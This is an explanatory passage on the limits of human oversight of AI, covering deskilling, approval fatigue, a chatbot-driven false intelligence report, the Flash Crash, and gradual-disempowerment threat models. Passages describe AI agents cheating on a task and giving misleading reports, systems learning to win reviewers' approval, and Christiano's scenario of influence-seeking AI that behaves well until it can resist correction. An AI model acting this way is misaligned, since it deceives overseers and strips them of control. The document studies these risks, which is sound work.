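The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced it at the end of 2021. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The data covered 1,443 examinations by 19 doctors, and HMP Global Learning Network reports a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the fall.

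The comparison was not randomised, so something else may have changed between the two periods, such as the doctors' workload or the mix of patients. According to The Hospitalist, the researchers were surprised that detection fell more in centres that had started with higher rates, and concluded that even highly skilled doctors can be affected. But if a centre's first rate was high partly by luck, it would probably have fallen anyway. The doctors may also have kept their skill but looked less carefully when the AI was off, which would be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

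However, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a colonoscopy study by Okumura and colleagues, calls the study's results a reassuring signal. It is therefore still uncertain whether AI generally makes endoscopists worse at working without it.

A much-discussed study of essay writing is weaker evidence. It used EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp, and found less connectivity between brain regions in people who wrote with a language model. Mitchell and colleagues cite it as initial evidence that AI use has negative effects on cognition. But we would expect people to use their brains less during a task when a machine does part of it, as they do with a calculator. Lower connectivity while writing doesn't show that they have lost any lasting ability, or that they would miss errors in someone else's essay.

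Mitchell and colleagues warn that beginners who learn a task with an AI agent may never develop the knowledge they would need to supervise the agent. Studies of experienced doctors can't detect this problem, because those doctors trained without AI.

### Cognitive debt

An organisation may not notice that its staff depend on AI until the AI fails. Meng (2026) models this problem mathematically in *Cognitive Debt*. A person's cognitive debt is the stock of work they have produced with AI that they could not reproduce, check or correct themselves. In the model, this debt doesn't affect output while the AI works normally. When the AI breaks down or can't handle a problem, output falls in proportion to both the debt and the severity of the failure.

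People in the model estimate the risk of failure from how often failures have happened, so they feel safer after each period without one. If each year without a failure reduces their estimate by a tenth, a perceived risk of 10% falls to about 3.5% after ten such years. Meanwhile, they rely more on AI, their debt grows, and the true risk rises. After a failure, people who still have targets to meet may even use more AI to repair the damage.

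The model is not based on data. It assumes that users learn only from past failures, but a hospital could find its hidden dependence on AI sooner by having doctors work without it one day a month. The model also assumes that normal output is proportional to people's unaided skill, so a manager would see output fall as skills faded, unless more or better AI made up the difference.

### Approving what agents do

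AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks, strain human review in all these ways. An agent updating a company's software may ask its user to approve dozens of actions. Mitchell and colleagues point out that the user must both get the work done and supervise the agent, and that frequent requests lead to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve.

Reviewers can't realistically read everything, because an agent produces plans, reasoning, commands and messages to other programs faster than anyone can follow them. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers took shortcuts, such as treating an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it would do, or assuming that code was correct because it passed its tests. An agent's report may also be misleading or conceal a failure.

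One argument is that overseeing AI weakens the abilities oversight requires. It builds on an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. As a machine handles more routine work, its operators get less practice, yet they must still take over in rare and difficult cases.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers treat approval as a sign of success, then when a tired user approves a smooth summary without checking it, that approval helps train the next system to write smooth summaries. This is plausible, but they have not measured it. In Sharma and colleagues' test on Claude, a preference model did little to strengthen or correct disempowering answers, which suggests that such loops are not always strong.

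Human review can also fail because important doubts are lost when material is shortened for a busy reviewer. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (Hill, 2026) describes how this can happen even when an analyst, an AI summariser and a manager each do competent work. If a warning has an 80% chance of being kept in each of four rewrites, it has only a 41% chance of reaching the executive who signs. She may fully understand the final page and still lack a reason to refuse. Hill's theory is not yet backed by data, and a good summary can be short and still state its doubts.

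Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West, a researcher at the Swiss university EPFL, apply the concern to AI as a whole in a 2026 editorial in *Science*. According to the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Gia Lai, they worry about three trends:

- AI systems increasingly design and improve other AI systems, in ways people struggle to understand.
- Groups of AI agents may communicate in forms that drift away from human language.
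- AI can infer people's fears and insecurities from their online behaviour.

Some researchers see people's declining understanding of AI, rather than its growing power, as the greatest danger. AI's growing understanding of people creates a different problem for review, because a system that understood its reviewer well enough could learn to win her approval.

People can sometimes review long and complex work, as when mathematicians use a proof checker to verify the steps of a long proof. But no such program can certify that a family deserves a benefit or that a ship is carrying weapons.

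### The moral crumple zone

When an automated system fails, the person who approved its decision may take the moral and legal blame despite having had little chance to prevent the failure. In a 2019 paper, which the Straits Times column quotes, the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

Suppose the official with 48 seconds per decision wrongly stops a family's benefits. Her employer can discipline her and announce that it has dealt with the problem. But it has not changed the workload or the software, so her replacement will probably make the same kind of mistake.

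Holding reviewers responsible can also make them more careful, so excusing them from all blame would be a mistake. Blame is fairest and most useful when reviewers had the time and information to do better. If they did not, the responsibility belongs mainly to whoever designed the job.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

In a 2026 case, human review first failed and then worked. CNN reported it on 18 September, citing four people with knowledge of the incident. The Pentagon and the command involved did not respond to CNN's questions, so there is no official confirmation.

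According to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, the incident happened in the spring, during the US war with Iran. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the cargo of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report and sent it out.

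Commanders treated the report as accurate. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and military aircraft were in the air when officials looked at the report more closely. They found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and they called off the operation. RBC-Ukraine, citing the *Daily Mail*, credits a single person with questioning the report, but the fuller accounts of CNN's story mention only "officials".

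The case supports human review in that people examined the evidence and used their power to stop the operation. But the analyst had missed the error, and so had everyone who acted on the report before the aircraft took off. The report's standard format probably made the error harder to catch, since officers are used to trusting such reports and could not see that a chatbot had supplied the main conclusion.

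One case can't show how often the last check works. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* says that, according to CNN's sources, comparable errors had happened before, but it doesn't say how many were caught. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* notes that nobody has said which checks the report went through before it reached the operation's planners. The second look would be better evidence for review if a formal procedure prompted it than if somebody happened to feel uneasy.

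People have also made this kind of mistake without AI. In 1993 the United States believed that another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran, but an inspection found none. In 2026, AI may have let one analyst produce a convincing false report quickly, while involving fewer colleagues who might have objected.

### When review works

Human review can still be useful. A reviewer has a good chance of catching errors if she has enough time, information from outside the system, regular practice and the power to refuse. Airlines have worked for decades to keep pilots in practice. They train pilots in how automation can fail and encourage them to fly by hand occasionally, according to the Straits Times column.

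Feedback and rewards for accuracy also help people catch errors. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, some people earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the comparison group. They also followed its correct answers slightly more often, so they were better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious. But they still accepted most of the wrong answers.

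Many reviewers never find out whether they were right. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an AI's output to see whether the reviewer notices. A few are enough to expose a serious problem, because a reviewer who catches only half the errors has about a 3% chance of catching five in a row. Mitchell and colleagues admit that this is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could misuse the results. They also recommend giving reviewers breaks, rotating them between tasks and separating them from anyone who gains from an approval.

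People adapted to search engines without such measures, but Mitchell and colleagues doubt that they will adapt to AI agents the same way. They argue that people read search results before acting on them, whereas an agent acts as soon as its user approves, and that agents are changing too fast for habits to catch up. The Wharton results suggest that people can adapt when they find out about mistakes quickly. The benefits official is much less likely to adapt, because she may never hear from the family she refused.

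Human review may also make good decisions worse. Hill cites a 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that people and AI working together did no better on average than the better of the two alone. If the AI performs better alone, a reviewer who often overrules it could do harm. But people may still want someone who can stop an unacceptable decision, even if decisions become somewhat less accurate on average.

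### Judging before the machine answers

A reviewer can keep her judgment independent by recording it before she sees the AI's answer. In a 2021 experiment, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos compared several ways of making people think before they accepted an AI's advice, including asking for their own decision first. As a group, these designs reduced over-reliance more than explaining the advice did, but people rated the most effective ones worst.

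People may still change an answer they wrote down before seeing the AI's. Glickman and Sharot's participants always answered first, yet they switched to the network's answer in about a third of disagreements, and even their first answers drifted towards its bias.

Suppose an AI system misses 10 cancers. A radiologist who judges the scans before seeing the AI's answers would catch about seven of them, based on the higher detection rate in the eye-tracking study (71%). If she then defers to the AI in a third of those cases, she catches about five. A radiologist who sees the AI's answers first catches only 39%, or about four. Deferring therefore removes most of the benefit of judging first, unless the first judgment still affects the outcome, for example because every disagreement goes to a second radiologist.

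Judging first also takes as long as doing the work without AI, so it loses much of the time AI was supposed to save. A hospital could limit the extra time by requiring radiologists to judge first on only one scan in ten, chosen at random. That would keep them in practice and show how often they disagree with the system, though a hospital under pressure to cut costs might drop even this requirement.

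## Why organisations hand decisions to machines

A hospital saves money and gives patients their results sooner when it stops asking radiologists to judge scans before the AI does. If the AI is accurate, this may be a sensible choice. But if every hospital does the same, the country may have few radiologists with enough practice to notice an error that the AI makes everywhere. Although no hospital wants this, a single hospital can't prevent it by itself.

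### Two stories about losing control

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes a loss of control in two parts. In the first, AI makes organisations far better at reaching goals that are easy to measure. A police force, for example, can count reported crimes more easily than it can tell how many crimes it has prevented. For a while, the force lowers the count by preventing crime, but eventually it finds easier ways, such as suppressing complaints and hiding its own failures. People notice and improve the measures until that job becomes too complicated for them. They then automate it too and judge the results by another measure. Meanwhile, many people really are getting richer, so even well-informed people disagree about whether anything is wrong.

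In the second part, some AI systems seek influence for its own sake. Training keeps whatever performs well, and a system seeking influence would perform well to get more responsibility. Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce such systems, but any it did produce would behave well for as long as people could replace them. A war or a cyberattack might then set off a chain of failures from which people could not recover, or leaders might give an order and find that it had no effect. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), he adds that by then AI systems would be doing almost all the world's work and would oppose any attempt to reverse the change.

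*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (Critch, 2021) tells a story in which companies buy software to advise managers, then let it manage, because those that keep human managers fall behind. The most automated companies, in industries such as construction, materials and utilities, trade more and more with one another and become a "production web" that needs nothing from anyone outside it. Their goods are so cheap that nobody can make a legal case against them, and their own boards can't tell whether they still serve people. By the time everyone agrees that they don't, people depend on them for basic needs. Eventually the companies use up the farmland and drinking water that people need to survive.

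Critch varies the story to show that its details hardly matter. The outcome is the same if engineers lose their jobs before managers do, or if banks automate to keep up. Competition drives each version, so shutting down or fixing one company would only let another take its place.

Christiano's account assumes that developers have not solved intent alignment, the problem of building AI that tries to do what its users want, while Critch's assumes only that each system satisfies its owners well enough for them to keep using it. Christiano questioned whether that is enough, asking Critch why a company whose AI served its shareholders would keep operating while those shareholders ran out of food. Critch replied that each board would tell its automated chief executive to stop consulting it, because meetings slow the company down, while wishing that all the other boards would stop doing the same.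 Christiano thinks that looking after people costs so little that companies that do it would fall behind their competitors only very slowly.

Ordinary competition is almost enough to explain the early steps of Critch's story, but the ending is much harder to explain. An AI system that served its owners even fairly well should warn them that they were about to lose their water supply, and governments would have strong reasons to act on the warning.

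### Pressures to adopt

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose influence even if every AI system followed its instructions. They expect several pressures to push organisations towards AI. One is competition, since a company that keeps close human oversight may make decisions more slowly and at higher cost than its rivals. Another is how quickly AI can be scaled up. Training a radiologist takes more than a decade, but a hospital can run another copy of an AI system as soon as it can pay for the computing.

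Gaps in regulation add to these pressures. Employers who hire people must pay payroll taxes and follow rules on wages and safety, but few equivalent rules cover AI. Suppose a clerk costs a firm £40,000 in wages and £6,000 in tax, and an AI system does the same work for £43,000. The firm saves £3,000 by replacing her, even though the AI costs £3,000 more than her wages.

States also compete with one another, so a government that relies on people for defence or economic planning may fear falling behind one that doesn't. AI officials also appeal to rulers because, unlike human officials, they don't build their own power bases or refuse orders on grounds of conscience, at least if the government can control them.

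The last pressure begins before AI can do the job. People and firms stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace, which Kulveit and colleagues call anticipatory disinvestment. Suppose a hospital can train a specialist for £100,000, and she then saves it £15,000 a year. If the hospital expects AI to take over after five years, it expects to get back only £75,000, so it doesn't train her. If the AI is not ready until the eighth year, training her would have paid off, but the hospital now has no specialist and has to use whatever AI it can buy.

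### A game between two insurers

Suppose two insurers use AI to settle claims, and each must decide whether to keep paying people to review its decisions. Each makes a profit of 10 before the following changes, in millions of pounds:

- Review costs an insurer 2.
- An insurer without review settles claims faster and takes 3 of profit from a rival that still has it.
- Each insurer's unreviewed mistakes cost it 1 in complaints and cost the other insurer 2, because customers lose trust in the whole industry. They also cost customers 5.

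| Choices | Profits without liability | Profits if insurers pay for customers' losses |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep review | 8 each | 8 each |
| One drops it | 12 for that insurer, 3 for the other | 7 for that insurer, 3 for the other |
| Both drop it | 7 each | 2 each |

Without liability, an insurer gains 4 by dropping review whatever its rival does. Its profit rises from 8 to 12 if the rival keeps review, and from 3 to 7 if the rival has dropped it. So both drop it and make 7 each, although each would make 8 if both kept it. Their customers lose 10 in total.

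Liability stops both insurers from dropping review if its expected cost to each is more than 4. When insurers have to pay the full 5, each does better to keep review whatever the other does. But if only half of the wronged customers find out and win compensation, the expected cost falls to 2.5, and both insurers drop review again. To prevent that, courts would have to compensate customers for more than 80% of their losses or impose damages larger than the harm. The larger damages may be needed, because many victims of automated decisions never learn about the mistake.

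Any legal requirement for human review also has to cover the quality of that review. Otherwise an insurer could keep one reviewer who approves every claim in seconds, settle claims as fast as a rival with no review, and cite her in court as evidence of human review.

Two insurers that compete year after year may keep human review even without liability, because each knows that if it drops review, the other will follow. With these numbers, that is enough to deter them if each values next year's profit at 80% or more of this year's. The deterrent is weaker with 50 insurers than with two, and an explicit deal between them might break competition law. The game also assumes that review prevents mistakes. If reviewers only approve what the AI suggests, as they often do, dropping review does customers no harm.

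### When people are too slow

Competition can lead organisations to remove a reviewer who was doing a useful job, but some decisions happen too fast for any person to review. The best-documented example is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, which *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) reconstructed from records of individual trades.

US markets were already nervous that afternoon, partly about Greece. At 2:32 a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it held. The value of these contracts follows the S&P 500 share index. The company left the selling to a program set to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

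High-frequency traders, whose programs can buy and sell within a fraction of a second, were among the first buyers. They soon began passing the contracts back and forth among themselves. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that they traded 27,000 contracts within seconds while adding only about 200 to their holdings. This trading raised the volume, and the fund's program sold faster when volume rose. This loop's gain is 0.09 times the number of trades that follow from each contract the program sells, counting the sale itself, so it reaches 1 at about 11 trades per contract.

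By 2:45:28 the price of the E-mini had fallen 5.1% in 13 minutes, and orders to buy it had shrunk to less than 1% of their level that morning. The exchange's software then stopped trading for five seconds. According to the Institute for Financial Markets (2011), traders could still place, change or cancel orders during the pause, but the exchange completed none of them. Some sellers held back and more buyers appeared. Trading resumed at 2:45:33, and the price rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes, even though the fund's program kept selling until 2:51.

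The pause applied only to the E-mini. Elsewhere, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds went through at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels. Most prices had recovered by 3:08.

Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse. The official report, published that September, blamed only a firm's abrupt selling to protect its investments, not market manipulation. The journalist Kevin Drum (2010) found this less reassuring than it sounds, because regulators can at least try to police manipulation, whereas a large sale is ordinary business. Manipulation may still have played a part. In 2015 US authorities charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with manipulating the E-mini market, including on the day of the crash. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to wire fraud and to spoofing, which means placing orders intending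 to cancel them. How much his orders contributed to the crash is still disputed.

Five seconds is too short for anyone to work out why a market is falling. People stopped the crash only by writing the rule for the pause beforehand. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reports that in June regulators approved more such pauses, halting trading for five minutes across all US exchanges in any share whose price moved 10% within five minutes. People can therefore keep some control over a process that is too fast for them, as long as they can set limits in advance and somebody can enforce those limits on everyone at once.

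Nobody can do that for two opposing armed forces. A commander who pauses to think can't be sure the enemy will pause too. As the previous section described, AI has already cut the time between finding a target and attacking it, so each side has a reason to remove whatever slows it down.

A nuclear missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, so after detection and warning a leader might have ten minutes or less to decide whether to retaliate. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more. An automatic system might have passed the warning on, or even launched a counterattack.

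Critch imagines a "flash war" in which such a false alarm leads to catastrophe. In one version, machines retaliate automatically. In another, people make the final decision but have orders to retaliate if the system reports an attack, and the result is the same. These scenarios are fictional, but they show that Petrov was useful because he had his own reasons for doubt and was willing to act on them.

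Governments and companies disagree about what limits to place on the use of AI. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #156 Part 1* (2026), the Pentagon wanted AI companies to allow "all legal uses" of their systems, while Anthropic accepted military use but not fully autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The Pentagon threatened to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. But rivals can sometimes agree on limits. In November 2024, the American and Chinese presidents affirmed that people should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons.

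### What organisations have handed over so far

Figures on AI adoption usually count tasks, so they are a poor guide to who makes the decisions. AI could draft every letter a benefits office sends without deciding anything, whereas AI that only picks which claims officials investigate does less work but affects who loses their benefits.

In May 2026 Google announced that a few dozen AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. A team of researchers writing in Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, pointed out that the prompt was many thousands of lines long. After the agents appeared to cheat in an earlier run, people had also added measures to prevent it and rerun the task. The agents did an impressive amount of work, but people had chosen the goal, specified it in detail and decided which run to accept.

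The same is often true inside the companies that build AI. Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025. They said they used its model Claude in about 60% of their work, but most thought they could fully hand over no more than a fifth of it. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. In an August 2026 essay listed in *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor concluded from two case studies that agents could not yet do open-ended AI research. Agents are improving quickly, so that may soon change. Even then, a laboratory could let AI write all its code and run all its experiments while people decided what to study and what to release.

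Personal agents have come closer to making decisions for their users. OpenAI's Operator, released in January 2025, could fill an online shopping basket, but it asked users to enter their own payment details and approve the order. By late 2026 people could buy agents that send email and make purchases through accounts the user has connected. A user who has an agent reorder the same printer ink has already decided what to buy, but one who asks it to choose and book a holiday hands over most of the decision and may not know which hotels it ruled out.

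Businesses are adopting agents for similar reasons. The Gradient Institute (2025) reports that organisations were starting to use them because they automate tasks cheaply and let professionals do more valuable work. These are good reasons, but we can't tell from them how many decisions the professionals keep.

Most reported uses in government also involve tasks rather than decisions. In June 2025 the British government published the results of a trial in which 20,000 officials used an AI assistant, mainly for jobs such as drafting and summarising. It estimated that the assistant saved them an average of 26 minutes a day. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister named an AI system called Diella as a minister and said it would take over decisions on public contracts, though the appointment alone does not establish who chooses the contractors.

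Governments can also hand important decisions to very simple software, so a system's capability is a poor guide to how much it decides. From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme averaged people's annual income across the year and compared the result with what they had reported while claiming benefits. It then sent repayment demands, usually without an official checking them first. The scheme unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people, many of whom had simply earned more in some months than in others.

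### Why the handover may be slow

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case that AI will change society gradually, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity. Factory owners gained little from electric motors for decades, until they redesigned their buildings and retrained their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly too, because organisations change more slowly than technology. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but its use accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

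Organisations are especially cautious about handing decisions to machines where errors can do serious harm. The essay describes a tool from Epic for warning hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's tests, partly because it used information on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because engineers could not let them learn by trial and error, which would have caused crashes.

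Narayanan and Kapoor also reviewed about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, for instance to assess criminals or detect child abuse. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods. This is good evidence that institutions adopt new AI slowly when lives are at stake. It is weaker evidence that people still make the decisions, because an old formula can also replace an official's judgment, as it did in Robodebt.

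Tasks that only people can do may also hold up a whole process. Suppose a licence application takes ten hours of work, including two for an official to inspect the site. If AI does the other eight hours a hundred times faster, the total falls to 2.08 hours. The office can then process nearly five times as many applications, but even an infinitely fast AI could not raise that to more than five times. The official has become indispensable, but her managers also have a much stronger reason to look for a way round her inspection, because skipping it would now save 96% of the time rather than 20%.

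Customers often prefer to deal with people. In a Gartner survey of 5,728 customers in December 2023, 64% said they would rather companies did not use AI for customer service. The payments company Klarna said in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 agents. A year later its chief executive admitted that cutting costs had lowered quality. The company kept the assistant but began hiring people again so that customers could always reach one.

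The law can also require a human role. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, including many of those used in hiring, credit and public benefits. Companies must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, disregard their output and stop them. For most uses of remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The Act does not apply to military systems.

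These duties were due to take effect in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, partly because the technical standards were not ready. The European Parliament and member states then backed start dates of 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. Supporters of the delay argued that the original timetable would burden European companies, which shows that competition puts pressure on the law too. Even if Article 14 is well enforced, it can guarantee people only the ability to overrule a system, which they may not use.

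Narayanan and Kapoor have largely kept to their view as AI has improved. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says the framework holds unless there is a sudden break with the past, such as AI rapidly improving itself. He takes that possibility seriously but argues that no laboratory achievement will put everyone out of work overnight. Their team has also proposed measuring agents' reliability separately from their accuracy, because reliability lags behind, as the Berkman Klein Center (2026) notes. An agent that books the right flight 95% of the time may be useless to a travel company if nobody can predict the other 5%.

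Employment figures have so far supported Kapoor and Narayanan. In May 2026 they cited the journalist Derek Thompson's observation that US unemployment was below 5%, and that employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable to AI. But people can keep their jobs and still stop making the decisions, as radiologists do if they stay on and defer to the machine. Kapoor and Narayanan also accept that slow adoption offers no protection against criminals, who can misuse AI without first reorganising a company.

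Narayanan says in Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* that AI's effects will take decades, not months or years. Kulveit and colleagues could accept that timetable, since gradual disempowerment does not depend on speed. The forum post *AI is Not Normal Technology* similarly objects that change can start gradually and still be unlike anything before it.

The main disagreement is over what people will do with those decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect controlling AI to become a growing part of most people's work, and they cite the trading halts that followed the Flash Crash as an example of regulators catching up. Regulators acted within weeks of that crash, which everyone could see. If an insurer quietly drops its reviewers, there may be no visible event to prompt regulators to act.

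## The combined argument, premise by premise

Suppose a county benefits office lets an AI system decide claims and dismisses most of its caseworkers. The caseworkers used to hear from families whose benefits had stopped for no good reason, and sometimes one of them told a councillor or a reporter. With fewer caseworkers, fewer of these stories reach the council or the press. The council hears about fewer errors, so it lets the AI handle housing applications too, and dismisses the housing staff who might have noticed the next problem.

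The combined argument about AI is that displacement and poor sense-making could reinforce each other across a whole society until people can no longer recover control. Displacement would worsen sense-making because people who no longer make decisions also stop learning from them. Poorer sense-making would then lead to more displacement because people don't object to problems they can't see.

### How strongly the two problems could drive each other

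Several papers each describe one half of this loop. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people may not notice small losses of control until they have ceded authority. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that as people get worse at telling fact from fiction, collective decisions deteriorate without any single decisive failure. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes the reverse effect, in which operators become passive supervisors and lose the awareness they need to spot anomalies or challenge the AI. None of these papers measures how strong either effect is across a whole society.

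A simple calculation shows why the strength matters. Suppose each unit of damage to sense-making causes *b* units of lost control, and each unit of lost control causes *c* units of damage to sense-making. Each trip round the loop then adds *bc* times the damage added by the previous one, so an initial shock of 1 to sense-making causes total damage of 1/(1 − *bc*). This is about 1.3 when *b* and *c* are both 0.5, and 5.3 when both are 0.9. If one is 0.9 and the other 0.1, the total is about 1.1, so a society can keep the loop weak by weakening either link.

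But each problem may also have a loop of its own, as when a rumour spreads or a reviewer loses skill and relies more on the AI. If each of these loops has a gain of *g*, the total becomes (1 − *g*)/((1 − *g*)² − *bc*).

| *b* and *c* | Total damage with no other loops | Total damage if each problem also has its own loop with a gain of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 1.04 | 2.4 |
| 0.4 | 1.2 | 5.6 |
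| 0.5 | 1.3 | Grows without limit |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | Grows without limit |

If each problem had a gain of 0.5, either one alone would only double a shock. Together they can reach the threshold, so researchers who study them separately could find both manageable and miss the danger. However, nobody has measured *b* or *c*, and either could be negative if people respond to a loss of control by paying more attention.

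### The six claims of Kulveit and colleagues

Kulveit and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by looking mainly at institutions. They make six claims:

1. Economies, governments and other large social systems now serve human preferences fairly well, though nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People influence these systems explicitly, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems need human labour and thought.
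3. If the systems need people less, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. Trouble in one system can spread to others, as when companies use their wealth to change the law.
6. If enough systems drift at once, people could lose the ability to command resources or influence outcomes, and eventually even to keep themselves alive.

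Implicit influence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it. The closest comparison Kulveit and colleagues offer is with rentier states, which live mainly on income from oil or other natural resources. A government that taxes wages needs its citizens to work, so it has a reason to educate them and give them some say. That reason is weaker when the government's money comes from oil, and it would be similarly weak if the money came from taxes on AI companies.

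The comparison with oil states has limits. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it still is one. Political scientists also disagree about how much oil contributes to autocracy elsewhere. But even the richest oil state needs people as soldiers, police and clerks, while a highly automated state might not. The effects of governments no longer needing people at all could therefore be more severe than those seen in oil states.

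A government could make up for lost wages, perhaps by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues warn that using one institution to correct another shifts the burden onto the first. A family that once lived on wages would then depend on the state for its living as well as its rights. If the state later stopped serving its citizens, they could not threaten to strike.

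The essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that some people would still own shares, land and other capital. If AI earned no wages, all income would go to these owners. Kulveit replies that property rights also depend on the state, and that someone can receive money in name only. Britain's tax office, for example, still collects revenue in the name of the king, who has very little say in how the government spends it. The objection is still a good reason to doubt that every human would become poor, but it gives little reason to think that people who own nothing would avoid poverty.

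### Bales's polycrisis model

In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) makes a broader argument that also covers cyberattacks, weapons and accidents. It has three premises. The first, HARMS, is that AI will cause several distinct kinds of harm. The second, INTERACTION, is that these harms together will be much worse than the sum of their separate effects. The third, CATASTROPHE, is that the combined harm will cause or amount to an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

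Suppose hackers damage a city's water treatment works, which by itself would make 1,000 people ill. A false rumour that warnings to boil water are a hoax would normally harm nobody. But if both happen at once, people ignore a real warning and 5,000 fall ill.

Bales believes INTERACTION mainly because some harms make a society less able to deal with the rest. Unemployment and inequality can provoke unrest. Repeated emergencies can exhaust institutions, as when Covid left Britain's health service with little spare capacity. Wealthy people can buy protection, so they may not notice the harm or have much reason to act.

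The remaining mechanism, a degraded epistemic environment, connects his model to the argument about sense-making. Disinformation leads some people to false beliefs and others to distrust reliable sources, while AI changes society so quickly that even careful people struggle to keep up. People then find it hard to agree on what the problems are, which makes every other harm harder to address.

Bales starts from a world much like today's, in which no single actor dominates, people can keep up with the pace of change at least with the help of AI tools, and no AI agent pursues a goal without limit. He also assumes that AI quickly becomes more capable and more widely used. The first three assumptions describe only the starting point, so they can stop being true later in the model.

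Bales claims only that such a catastrophe is plausible enough to investigate, and he deliberately leaves out most of AI's benefits. NASA engineers similarly study how a mission could fail without arguing that it will. The model therefore can't show whether the harms would outweigh the correction. Bales notes that harms can also interact helpfully, since a dramatic accident might lead to careful regulation that prevents others.

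### The argument in six premises

Put together, the case for catastrophe runs as follows:

1. Feedback loops involving AI weaken sense-making on the scale of whole societies.
2. These loops outweigh the processes that correct errors.
3. People's effective control over important decisions declines.
4. Poorer sense-making and the loss of control reinforce each other.
5. People fail to recover control.
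6. The result is a catastrophe.

An argument with this many steps can seem more convincing than it is. If each of the six premises has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all six are true is about 26%. At 50% each, that chance falls below 2%.

That isn't the chance of a catastrophe, because some routes to one don't need every premise. Kulveit and colleagues could be right even if people's understanding of the world never got worse, since a well-informed public can still lose its bargaining power. Their case needs only a decline in human control, a failure to recover it and a catastrophic result. If each has an 80% chance, the chance of all three is about 51%. These percentages are illustrations, not estimates.

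### Whether the loops outweigh correction

Researchers have demonstrated many of the links in these loops. A neural network can exaggerate a bias it learned from people, chatbots can shift opinions, and programmers have largely stopped answering each other's questions in public. But nobody has shown a false belief passing through a whole loop and growing stronger across a society. Most of the effect of a persuasive conversation fades within months, and AI models have kept improving while the web has filled with their output.

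Small effects on individuals can add up if they all point the same way, as with a slight slant in one widely used chatbot. But this shows only that the loops could matter on a large scale.

AI also helps correct errors. It has talked people out of conspiracy theories and written useful notes on misleading posts. In mathematics and programming, where software can test an answer, AI probably does more to correct errors than to spread them.

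Feedback loops are more likely to outweigh correction on matters that people learn about only through reports. These include much of what people need to know to keep control, such as how often a benefits office refuses people unfairly, or whether the official who signs its letters reads them. The loops could therefore outweigh correction on these questions even if AI made people better informed about most other things.

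### How much control people have to lose

People who review an AI's decisions often accept its mistakes, and competition gives organisations reasons to drop the reviewers. Sharma and colleagues suggest that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI before competing with independent AI systems. If teams that defer heavily to AI get more done, they could win the work even when their output fits human values less well, and this change would not show up in employment figures.

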